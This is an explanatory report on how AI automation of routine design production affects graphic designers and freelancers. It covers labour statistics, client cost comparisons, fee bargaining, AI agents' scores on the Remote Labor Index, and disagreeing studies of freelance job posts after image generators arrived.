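# How AI automation of routine creative production affects graphic designers and freelance creative workers

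## How design work is bought, and which parts of it are routine

Graphic design is the craft of arranging images, type and colour to convey a message, usually for a paying business or other organization. Its products include logos, packaging, posters, brochures, web banners and social media images. Since 2022, clients have also been able to get many of these from generative AI, software that produces new images or text from a written request. A shop owner can type a sentence and have a flyer within a minute.

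Economists call it substitution when a client uses AI in place of a worker and so hires less labour. AI can also be a complement, making a worker's contribution more valuable and raising demand for that worker. Both can happen in graphic design at the same time, because graphic designers sell quite different things at quite different prices. It therefore helps to divide the trade into tiers, each with its own clients, prices and workers.

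### The tiers

| Tier | Typical clients | Usual price | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Larger companies, publishers, universities, charities | A salary | Employees, from juniors to art directors |
| Agencies and studios | Advertisers, firms launching or renewing a brand | A project fee or monthly retainer, from several thousand dollars up | Teams that mix senior and junior designers |
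| Local freelancers | Small and medium firms, agencies with too much work | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars a project | Independent professionals, often former agency or in-house staff |
| Low-price platform sellers | Sole traders, online shops, start-ups | Fixed packages, from about $5 to a couple of hundred dollars | Independent sellers, many of them abroad |
| Students and interns | Family firms, clubs, employers with placements | A low wage, a small fee or nothing | People building a portfolio |
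| Templates and stock images | Anyone willing to assemble the item | Free, or a small licence fee or subscription | The client |
| Design contests | Small firms that want many options | A prize, often a few hundred dollars | Many designers, of whom the client pays one |

The project prices are rough orders of magnitude, and a well-known freelancer can charge more than a small studio. A freelance platform is a website, such as Upwork or Fiverr, where clients hire independent workers for single projects. Many sellers there are overseas freelancers, who work from lower-wage countries for clients in richer ones.

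The tiers overlap. Many designers freelance on top of a salaried job, as *Graphic Designers*, an archived careers guide, noted years ago. Busy agencies pass work down to freelancers. Students need small jobs for more than the pay. According to the careers publisher Vault, employers judge applicants by their portfolios, which beginners fill with school projects and part-time or freelance jobs. Entry-level work, the paid work that normally goes to students, interns, recent graduates and new freelancers, therefore also serves as training.

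### How many designers there are, and what they earn

American employers had 197,830 graphic designers on their payrolls in May 2025, at a median pay of $62,960 a year, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics data compiled in Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026). The lowest-paid tenth earned $39,520 or less and the best-paid tenth $104,910 or more, according to Office Blues' *Graphic Designers Salary*, which uses the same survey. The Bureau's overview of design occupations, last updated in August 2025, gives the May 2024 median of $61,300, as do careers sites such as MyFuture in its *Graphic Designers* page.

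That survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up about one in five American graphic designers. The Bureau's projections include them, according to the notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), and put the number of graphic designer jobs in the United States at 265,900 in 2024. (The Bureau moved its projections to a 2025 base in August 2026, so this count is one edition old.) Employers had 214,260 designers on their payrolls in May 2024. The difference of about 51,600 is 19% of the wider count, but it is only an estimate of self-employment because the two programmes differ in other ways too. Truity's *Graphic Designer* gives 19% for 2021, Vault gives 18%, and MyFuture, which does not state its basis, gives 23%.

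Agencies employ fewer graphic designers than their reputation suggests. According to Truity, specialized design firms held 9% of designer jobs in 2021, advertising and public relations firms another 9%, and printers 7%. More than half of all designers worked for other kinds of employers, many of them as in-house staff.

American statistics do not cover the bottom tiers well. An overseas freelancer who sells logos to clients in Texas does not appear in any US employment count, and a student who makes a flyer for cash rarely does. So if AI took work mainly from platform sellers abroad, the American figures could still look healthy. Global estimates are imprecise and include every kind of online work. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, cites a range of 154 million to 435 million online gig workers in 2023.

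### One project from brief to final files

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic with three staff is about to open and wants a brand. The owner asks a local freelancer for a logo.

At the first meeting, the designer asks where patients will come from. Most will be referred by local doctors and will first see the clinic's name on the referral letter. The owner also worries that the clinic will look like the gym next door, and had mentioned neither point when asking for a logo. The designer sketches several directions, drops the ones that resemble every other clinic, and shows the owner two. The owner prefers the weaker one, but the designer explains that its fine lines will disappear at letterhead size, and they settle on the other.

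Once they have chosen, the work becomes routine creative production, which means making standard visual or written items to a brief that leaves little to decide. The designer redraws the logo as clean outlines that print at any size, then makes a black-and-white version, a wide one for the sign and a square one for profile pictures. Three staff portraits taken on different days need retouching so that their light and background match. Business cards, appointment cards and a price list all follow one layout. The designer also makes a flyer for the opening and adapts it into a web banner and social media images in several sizes, each with a line or two of copy.

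Some of the remaining work takes little time but needs care. The designer checks that the typeface licence covers signs and web use, that the clinic may use the photographs, and that no similar business nearby has a similar mark. The designer then transfers the copyright in the logo to the owner in writing. The designer is also the person the owner calls if the cards are printed with a wrong telephone number.

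| Step | Routine production? |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the clinic needs | No |
| Concept and sketches | No |
| Choosing a direction with the owner | No |
| Logo variants | Yes |
| Retouching the portraits | Yes |
| Cards and price list to one layout | Yes |
| Resizing the flyer for web and social media | Yes |
| Checking and transferring rights | No |
| Answering for the result | No |

A step can take skill and still be routine. Good retouching takes years to learn, yet the designer who retouches those portraits has almost nothing to decide. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful test than skill. They score a task on how much knowledge it requires, how vague its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs, and they call it complex if it scores high on at least three of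 the four. Retouching scores high on knowledge at most. The concept scores high on all four, since its goal is vague, every later step depends on it and the important facts are in the owner's head. A rights check has a clear goal but is still complex, because it takes legal knowledge, depends on which typeface and pictures the designer chose, and requires knowing how this client will use them. The test does not cover answering for the result, which is a commitment and not a task.

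Designers might consider the first half of the project more important. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, the Department of Labor's profile of the occupation, rates the importance of thinking creatively at 98 and working with computers at 94. These ratings don't measure hours, though, and in the clinic's project the variants, cards and banners could easily take longer than everything else combined.

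The share of routine work also differs by tier. An agency sells the whole sequence and usually hands the later steps to its juniors. A low-price platform seller usually works from a short written brief, so the client gets a logo and its variants without the first meeting. Stephany similarly contrasts a basic logo, which a client can describe in a sentence and compare across sellers, with the work of a branding consultant, who combines design with market research and consumer psychology. Routine production is thus a minor part of what a senior designer sells but most of what beginners and low-price sellers do.

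### Cheaper design before generative AI

Clients had ways to avoid a designer's usual fee long before image generators. In the early 2000s, stock libraries such as iStockphoto began selling pictures for a few dollars, when traditional picture agencies often charged hundreds. Contest sites followed, including 99designs in 2008. A contest shifts the risk of a bad match from the client to the designers. If forty designers enter for a $300 prize, one earns $300 and the rest earn nothing, an average of $7.50 per entry.

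Fiverr opened in 2010 and took its name from the original price of a job, five dollars. Platforms like it list local and overseas freelancers on the same results page, where price is the easiest thing to compare. Clients come to see workers as interchangeable and choose more by price than by skill or record, which economists call commoditization. Canva, a browser-based design tool launched in 2013, took many small jobs off the market because an office manager could make a passable flyer from a template instead of hiring someone.

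Little of this shows up in the official pay data. Median pay for graphic designers rose 34% between 2015 and 2025 but fell 1.2% after inflation, by Adobe's calculation. Web and digital interface designers, who plan how a site or app works as well as how it looks, gained 17.8% over the same years. But the survey behind these numbers covers employees, so it would not show a collapse in the price of cheap logos.

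Employment in firms that specialize in graphic design fell 31% between 2000 and January 2025, while employment in interior design firms grew 70%, according to a chart on the data-sharing site Voronoi. This is a weak source, and the fall would also include work that moved in-house or to freelancers. However, most of the period came before generative AI, and the decline sped up after the 2008 financial crisis, so estimates of AI's effect on design work after 2022 have to account for a decline that had already begun.

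### AI exposure and difference-in-differences

Many studies of AI and jobs start from an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In a common version, researchers ask human raters or a language model whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each task on the occupation's official task list. If it could for six of a designer's ten tasks, the simplest score is 60%. The score measures what is feasible, not how many jobs are lost. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, cost, law and habit decide whether and how fast anyone uses AI for those tasks.

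The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, new in August 2026, combine five such measures. Three use judgements of what AI could do, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranks every occupation on each measure and sorts the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It warns that the categories do not forecast employment or pay. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top group, but the Bureau expects employment to fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers, as TechInformed reported.

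The scores are particularly weak for designers because most of the Bureau's inputs concern language models and leave out image generation. The three theoretical inputs are also based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The method treats tasks as independent, but in the clinic's project they affected each other. A designer who shrinks a logo to a profile picture may find that it is no longer legible and go back to the concept.

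To estimate the effects of AI exposure, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a less affected group. Suppose a platform carries 100 design posts a month before image generators arrive and 85 a month one year later, while posts in a comparison category, such as bookkeeping, fall from 100 to 95. Researchers would treat the 5-point fall in bookkeeping as the slowdown design would have had anyway and attribute the rest of design's decline to AI, for an estimated effect of minus 10 points.

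The estimate is accurate only if the comparison group shows what would have happened to design without AI. If the group includes bookkeeping and clients also use AI for that, the method subtracts part of AI's own effect as if it were an unrelated slowdown, and the estimate comes out too small. Clients may also spend the money they save on design in a comparison category, which then grows because of AI and makes the loss in design look larger than it was. The last row below shows a trade that was already shrinking.

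| What was really going on | Design posts after a year | Comparison posts after a year | Design posts had there been no AI | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI left the comparison group alone | 85 | 95 | 95 | −10 | −10 |
| AI caused the comparison group's whole fall | 85 | 95 | 100 | −10 | −15 |
| AI moved spending into the comparison group | 85 | 105 | 100 | −20 | −15 |
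| Design was already losing 5 more a year than the comparison group | 85 | 95 | 90 | −10 | −5 |

Researchers can partly address this by checking whether the two groups moved together before AI arrived, and by using many groups and years instead of two. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, follow 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and account for each occupation's usual level and each year's general movement. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records and control for shocks that affect a whole firm. They find a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. That figure is a gap between groups, which can open because the exposed group shrinks, the other group grows, or both.

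Exposure scores and difference-in-differences can also compound each other's errors. A researcher who uses scores built for language models may rate an image-heavy trade as lightly exposed and put it in the comparison group. The estimate will then be too small, for the reason given in the table's second row.

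## How a client decides between AI, a template and a paid designer

AI can produce a decent flyer without costing any designer a job. The client may still prefer a designer's version, or may never have planned to pay for a flyer at all. A simple formula separates these cases:

net benefit = value of the result to the client − price − (client's own hours × value of an hour)

The value is the most the client would pay for the finished item if getting it took no effort. The client's hours are the time spent finding a seller, writing the brief, checking drafts and asking for changes. A client who follows the formula chooses the option with the highest net benefit, and goes without the item if every option has a net benefit below zero.

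Take a café owner who wants a flyer and whose time is worth $25 an hour. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Value | Price | Owner's time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local freelancer | $320 | $250 | 1 hour, $25 | $45 |
| Overseas freelancer | $140 | $30 | 2 hours, $50 | $60 |
| Student | $125 | $60 | 1 hour, $25 | $40 |
| Template | $90 | $10 | 2 hours, $50 | $30 |
| AI | $130 | $1 | 2 hours, $50 | $79 |

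The owner uses AI, so the overseas freelancer loses the job. The AI flyer is slightly worse than the overseas freelancer's, and the owner values it $10 less, but it is $29 cheaper. Economists would call the overseas freelancer the next-best option, meaning the one the owner would have chosen without AI. The local freelancer makes by far the best flyer but would not have gotten this job even without AI, so local freelancers lose no work to AI here.

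Using AI for the flyer cuts the café owner's bill by 97%, from $30 to $1, but it cuts the full cost by only 36%, from $80 to $51, because the owner still spends two hours on it. Comparisons of AI and freelance prices usually leave out this time. *AI's first substitution*, a summary of research on business spending by the expense-management company Ramp, reports that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces. Firms in the middle group spent about $0.30. These ratios are also not clean price comparisons, since firms buy AI for many purposes and drop freelancers for many reasons.

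The formula also suggests why small contracts would go first. When little depends on the result, a designer's work is worth only slightly more to the client than AI's, and even a modest fee can exceed that difference. Upwork's management told investors in early 2026 that AI was hitting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

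### A client who cares more about quality

Suppose the same flyer announces the café's opening and goes to every home nearby, so that each version is worth 50% more to the owner. The local freelancer gives a net benefit of $480 − $250 − $25 = $205, compared with $144 from AI and $130 from the overseas freelancer. The owner hires the local freelancer, as they would have done before AI, so nobody loses work.

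AI affects clients differently across the range between these two cafés. The next table keeps the prices and hours fixed and multiplies all five values by the same factor, where 1 represents the first café.

| Factor | Choice without AI | Choice with AI | Who loses the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | No flyer | No flyer | Nobody |
| 0.39 to 0.57 | No flyer | AI | Nobody |
| 0.57 to 1.08 | Overseas freelancer | AI | Overseas freelancer |
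| 1.08 to 1.18 | Local freelancer | AI | Local freelancer |
| Above 1.18 | Local freelancer | Local freelancer | Nobody |

The student and the template never come second in this table, but small changes in the assumptions can put either one there. If the owner already knows the template software and needs only half an hour, the template's net benefit rises to $67.50, ahead of every human seller. If the owner's time is worth $45 an hour and the factor is 0.9, the student comes second to AI, because briefing a student in person takes half as long as dealing with a seller abroad.

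The formula assumes that clients know what each result will be worth. With AI, they can look at the flyer before deciding whether to use it, but a freelancer's client has only a portfolio and some ratings to go on. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a gig market in which reputation stands in for value. Each bid's score is the worker's reputation to the power 0.6, divided by price to the power 0.4. A worker with a reputation of 0.6 outscores one with 0.9 by charging at least 46% less. Commoditization could be represented by raising the weight on price to 0.6 and lowering the weight on reputation to 0.4, in which case a 24% discount is enough. The workers in that market were AI agents and the researchers chose the weights, so the rule is only an illustration and doesn't measure how real clients choose.

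### Diversion shares

Diversion shares are the proportions of items now made with AI that would otherwise have come from each alternative, such as a template or a paid designer. Competition economists use the same idea in merger cases to work out where a shop's customers would go if it closed. The shares have to include items that nobody would have commissioned without AI, because otherwise every AI flyer is counted as a lost job.

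In the invented café example, if clients are spread evenly along the scale in the last table, 65% of the AI flyers would have come from overseas freelancers without AI, 12% would have come from local freelancers, and 23% would not have been made.

These are shares of items, and shares of income can look quite different. For every 100 AI flyers, overseas freelancers lose 65 jobs at $30, or $1,950, and local freelancers lose 12 jobs at $250, or $3,000. Local freelancers lose most of the income despite losing far fewer jobs, so AI "mainly" replaces cheap overseas work only when measured by number of jobs.

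The most direct way to measure diversion shares is to ask clients about the last item they made with AI: what they would have done without it, what that would have cost, and who made the previous one. People are unreliable about hypothetical choices, so their answers need to be checked against behaviour. A researcher could look at what clients bought during a long outage of an AI tool, or give randomly chosen firms access to one and compare their purchases with those of the rest. Purchase records alone are not enough because they omit students paid in cash and flyers that nobody would have ordered without AI.

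Surveys of small businesses mostly record whether a firm uses AI and for what, so they don't measure what share choose AI, a template or a paid designer. The nearest evidence concerns people doing tasks outside their own occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of American ChatGPT users, found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. Marketing was among the tasks that workers in many other occupations took up. OpenAI's summary in *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) puts the sample at more than 800,000 messages and gives the example of a small-business owner drafting copy without help.

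The formula describes this behaviour, but the data do not include the next-best option. An owner who asks ChatGPT for product copy counts the same whether the alternative was paying a copywriter $40 or having no copy. The number of messages is also a poor measure of lost work, since a single flyer might take one message or thirty.

### How many paid hours remain

Diversion shares concern the items AI makes. Designers also use AI themselves, and lower costs can lead clients to order more, so the total amount of paid work depends on three quantities:

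paid hours = projects × share given to a paid designer × hours per project

The example starts with 100 projects of 10 hours each, all of which go to paid designers. The table adds one change at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Change | Projects | Share paid | Hours each | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Designers need only 6 hours | 100 | 100% | 6 | 600 |
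| A fifth of clients do the work themselves | 100 | 80% | 6 | 480 |
| Cheaper design brings 30% more projects | 130 | 80% | 6 | 624 |
| Growth needed to break even | 208 | 80% | 6 | 1,000 |

The number of projects would have to rise by about 108% to restore the original hours. In this example, designers working faster reduces hours more than clients leaving does. If projects still took 10 hours, the 30% growth would more than make up for the clients who left, giving 130 × 0.8 × 10 = 1,040 hours.

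OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) raises the possibility that lower costs increase demand enough for employment to grow. If designers pass the whole time saving on to clients, so that prices fall by 40%, each 1% fall in price has to bring roughly 1.4% more projects for paid hours to hold steady. The 30% growth in the table corresponds to only about 0.5% more projects for each 1% fall. Demand for some kinds of design could well be responsive enough, such as social media images, which a shop can post daily. This seems less likely for logos, since a clinic needs only one even at half the price.

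Hours per project could also rise. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), a study that OpenAI and Upwork released in November 2026 found that hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours over their first 90 days than other contracts in the same subcategory and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. These are associations, and clients may mention AI more often when a project is large. Even if all 104 paid projects in the table ran 41% longer, they would total about 880 hours, short of the original 1,000.

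Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), divide the effects of automation into displacement, productivity and new tasks. Displacement lowers the share of projects that go to paid designers and the hours each project takes. The productivity effect raises the number of projects because each one costs less. The savings may also create jobs outside design, which the formula does not count. New tasks add hours, as when a client pays a designer to redraw an AI logo so that it prints cleanly on a van.

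Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but save too little to create much new demand. AI fits that description in the first café's case. Using it instead of the overseas freelancer leaves the owner $19 better off, which will not pay for many extra flyers, while the freelancer loses a $30 fee.

### Why fees can fall when AI does none of the work

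AI can reduce a designer's income even if every client stays. Each side's position in a negotiation depends on its outside option, which is what it would do if the talks failed. Having AI available improves the client's outside option, even if the client never uses it.

Suppose the second café's owner, who hires the local freelancer, can now negotiate the fee. The freelancer won't work for less than $150, and the two settle halfway between that and the most the owner would pay. That maximum is the price at which the owner does equally well by hiring the freelancer or taking the best alternative. Before AI, it was $480 − $25 − $130 = $325.

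| Situation | Owner's best alternative | Most the owner would pay | Agreed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Overseas freelancer, net benefit $130 | $325 | $237.50 |
| AI as in the earlier example | AI, net benefit $144 | $311 | $230.50 |
| AI improves until its flyer is worth $270 | AI, net benefit $219 | $236 | $193 |

In the last row, the fee has fallen by 19% for the same designer and the same flyer. This drop would not show up in a count of job posts or working designers. Some freelancers describe clients who cite AI when asking for a lower price, and the request can succeed even if the client has never tried the software.

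The freelancer's outside option can get worse at the same time. A freelancer who has lost other jobs to AI has more empty days and may lower their minimum fee from $150 to $120. The agreed fee then drops to $178.

Clients cannot always bargain down a fee by threatening to use AI. A seller of fixed $30 packages does not haggle, so any adjustment has to come through the listed price. The threat also has to be believable, so the pressure on fees depends on how well AI could do the particular job. A food company that needs packaging with legally required labels, in a file its printer will accept, gains little by threatening to use an image generator.

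### What AI can do with real design commissions

The most direct evidence on that point is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety built from finished freelance jobs. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including graphic design, video, architecture, audio and data analysis. Most came from experienced Upwork freelancers, who supplied the brief, the client's files and the work they had delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

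An AI agent (a model that can operate software and produce files over many steps) receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators' agreement rate was 94.4%.

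The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025, and the best score was still 4.17% in June 2026. That month Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said she did not expect rapid improvement, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Stronger models have come out since.

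Better models explain only part of the rise. In the original test, agents could spend at most $30 a project on generating their work, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the test, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work and sent it back for revision.

These scores understate the threat to low-priced work such as the café owner's flyer. The test requires AI to match a professional, and the $130 AI flyer would fail next to the local freelancer's $320 one, but the owner still picked it. A client who wants something passable for a noticeboard has a lower standard than the evaluators.

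For work like the clinic's brand, the scores probably overstate what AI can do. The professional who did each job also supplied its brief, and Mazeika and colleagues made sure that it contained enough information to complete the project. They excluded work that requires talking to the client, so the test leaves out the meeting in which a designer learns that patients will first see the logo on a referral letter. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this test and two others to track real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

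The scores can also help a client decide whether to let an agent try first and hire a designer only if it fails. On a $200 project, an 8.3% chance of success saves an average of $17 in fees, but the attempt can cost up to $50. With Fable 5, the average saving is $32, but the attempt can cost up to $150. Many attempts cost less than these limits, but the client must also spend time checking the result. If an attempt costs $50, the chance of success has to exceed 25% for the client to save money on average. Few clients would therefore gain from trying an agent on every kind of project in the test, though they might well gain on the kinds AI does best.

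Logos and advertising images are among those kinds. Even the 2025 models matched or beat the professional on several of them, and on some audio editing and report writing. The 15.8% pass rate covers all 23 categories, so the rate could be far higher for a simple logo and far lower for product models.

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the reasons for failure in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several faults. One agent submitted an 8-second video instead of the 8-minute one specified in the brief, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. Unusable files and inconsistencies would matter a great deal for routine production, because a client can't use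 a set of business cards, banners and price lists if the logo differs slightly on each or the printer can't open the file.

The newer models still fail in similar ways, if less crudely. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples:

- A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but it had simple rounded prongs that a professional would not deliver.
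- A tree-care company needed a one-minute animated advertisement set to a recorded voice. Newer models produced smoother animation and followed the audio more closely, but still fell short of the professional's video.
- A homeowner needed a measured floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

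None of Fable 5's three deliverables would have passed as finished work. A homeowner who only wants an idea of the bathroom might still be happy with the picture, but a builder working from the model would find the fault at once.

Agents are poor at checking visual work, and Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not verify their own output. To notice that a shrunken logo is no longer legible, for example, an agent has to open the file in the right program and look at it. Automated checking does not solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A client who relies on AI to check AI's work will accept much that a professional would reject, so the formula still has to include the client's own hours.

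Long design projects are no safer from AI than short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that AI models' pass rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly.

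## What happened to freelance job posts and earnings after image generators arrived

Freelance job posts change quickly after a new tool arrives, because a client who no longer needs a designer doesn't have to post the job. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became public in 2022, and the text generator ChatGPT followed on 30 November that year. Four research teams compared freelance work before and after these releases. One found that the average design freelancer got about 2% fewer jobs, another found that clients posted 17% fewer design jobs, and a third found no detectable change in design posts. The fourth studied text work and put most design work in its comparison group.

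These figures measure different things. On a typical platform, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client awards it to one of them or to nobody. The number of posts can therefore fall by more or less than the number of completed jobs, and each freelancer's earnings also depend on how many others are still bidding.

### Jobs and earnings per freelancer

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public profiles and work histories of Upwork freelancers, collected in April 2023. Its image analysis covers about 81,000 people and compares freelancers who offer design, image editing or art with those in other occupations. It excludes writers and editors because ChatGPT affected them. The AI period begins in April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2.

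In an average month, only 24% of the freelancers in the sample started a job. The average freelancer started 0.42 jobs and earned $230 a month, and about one in twenty earned more than $750.

After April 2022, the affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. The share who started any job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points. Those who found work earned 2.8% less, though this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

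The 2.1% is not quite what it seems. Ordinary logarithms cannot handle the many months in which a freelancer had no jobs, so the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

arcsinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

For large values of y, arcsinh(y) behaves like a logarithm, so a small change in it is close to a percentage change. Near zero, arcsinh(y) is almost equal to y. For people who average 0.42 jobs a month, a change of −0.021 is therefore closer to a loss of 0.021 jobs, or 5%, than to a loss of 2.1%. The share who found any work fell by 1.4 points, which is about 6% of 24%. A negative binomial model, which handles counts and zeros directly, gives a fall of 2.8%. So the average designer on Upwork probably lost between 3% and 6% of their jobs.

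The earnings figure has a worse problem, because it depends on the unit of money. Measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars would change nobody's income, but it would add ln(100), or about 4.6, to the measured size of every move between earning nothing and earning something. Because the share of people finding work fell by 1.4 points, the estimated drop in earnings would go from 5.2% to nearly 12%.

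When Hui and colleagues left out control variables, they estimated that jobs fell 3.2% and earnings 2.2%, though the earnings estimate is too imprecise to tell from zero. When they compared designers with the same designers a year earlier, jobs fell 4.3% and earnings 17%. But that comparison doesn't use another occupation to account for a general slowdown on the platform, so some of the 17% may have nothing to do with AI. Designers got somewhat less work in every version, but the size of the income loss is quite uncertain. The researchers also found no sign that a strong record protected a designer.

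### Posts for design work

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Hannane, Demirci and Zhu, 2025), published in *Management Science*, reports that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. An earlier version of the paper (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) describes the method in detail.

The data cover July 2021 to July 2023 and come from a large global platform that the researchers do not name. The main sample has about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from some 540,000 employers in 61 countries. Software sorted the posts into categories by the skills that clients tagged. The affected group is graphic design and 3D modelling. The comparison group, which the researchers call manual-intensive, is data entry, audio and video work. The AI period starts on 20 July 2022.

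For each category, the researchers took the logarithm of the number of posts in each country and week. Readers can recalculate the result from the averages before and after image generators arrived.

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
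| Audio | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

Job posts fell by an average of 0.34 log points in the image categories and 0.153 in the comparison categories. The difference of 0.187 means posts in the image categories fell 17% relative to the comparison categories (e^−0.187 ≈ 0.83). The relative fall was about 18.5% for graphic design and 15.5% for 3D modelling. If the data end at ChatGPT's release, the combined fall is 13%. The image and comparison categories had moved together before July 2022, which supports the comparison.

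Other methods give smaller estimates. The fall is about 12% in the negative binomial model, or 8% when only the period up to ChatGPT's release is counted. The comparison also covers only five categories, so the margins of error are less reliable than they look.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no fall in job posts for image work. They also studied an unnamed platform, from September 2021 to August 2023, and grouped 1.6 million posts into small submarkets requiring similar skills. Because they focused on ChatGPT, they tested image work only in an appendix.

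Liu and colleagues ran that test twice. The first test starts the AI period in July 2022 and stops before ChatGPT's release. Image posts fell by an estimated 0.2% relative to submarkets whose skills have little to do with language models. The second starts in December 2022, in case the publicity around ChatGPT sent clients to image tools as well, and the estimated fall was 5%. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, nor are the changes in bids, bids per post or the total value of contracts. They suggest that the image tools of the time were not powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs.

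Estimates that are not distinguishable from zero do not rule out a loss. Based on the standard errors, the first test is compatible with anything from an 8% fall in posts to an 8% rise, and the second with anything from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. For contract value, the first test's range runs from a 34% fall to a 13% rise, so it could not have detected a 5% loss of earnings.

### Why the estimates for image work disagree

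| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image work | Freelancers who offer design, image editing or art | Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling | Posts with any image-related skill tag |
| Comparison group | Other occupations, except writing | Data entry, audio and video posts | Posts whose skills are far from language models |
| What they count | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Posts per country and week | Posts per submarket and month |
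| AI period starts | April 2022 | 20 July 2022 | July 2022 or December 2022 |
| Result | −2.1% jobs, −5.2% earnings | −17% posts | No detectable change |

The two teams that counted posts disagree most sharply. Neither names its platform, but they may have studied the same one, since one team counted 2,712 different skill tags and the other 2,719, over almost the same two years. If so, their results must differ because of their methods.

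A large part of the estimated decline in image posts relative to comparison posts may come from how Demirci and colleagues weight countries. In their sample, graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of posts before July 2022 to 30.2% after. The comparison categories, data entry, audio and video, together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. The number of image posts per comparison post therefore fell by only 1%, from 2.27 to 2.24.

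The 17% and the 1% can come from the same data because the main estimate gives every country equal weight, whether it posts five design jobs a week or five hundred. It also gives audio the same weight as data entry, which had about ten times as many posts. The relative fall in design was therefore probably larger in countries that post little. The researchers say their results hold when they add the countries together, but these shares suggest the fall would then be nearer 7%, with the three comparison categories still weighted equally. The pooled numbers are more relevant to how many jobs designers lost in total, and they are closer to what Liu and colleagues found.

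The measured fall in graphic design also depends on the comparison group. It was about 10% against data entry alone and about 25% against audio alone. Data entry is an awkward comparison because AI or ordinary software may also have replaced data entry workers. Video is awkward too if clients who saved money on images spent it on video.

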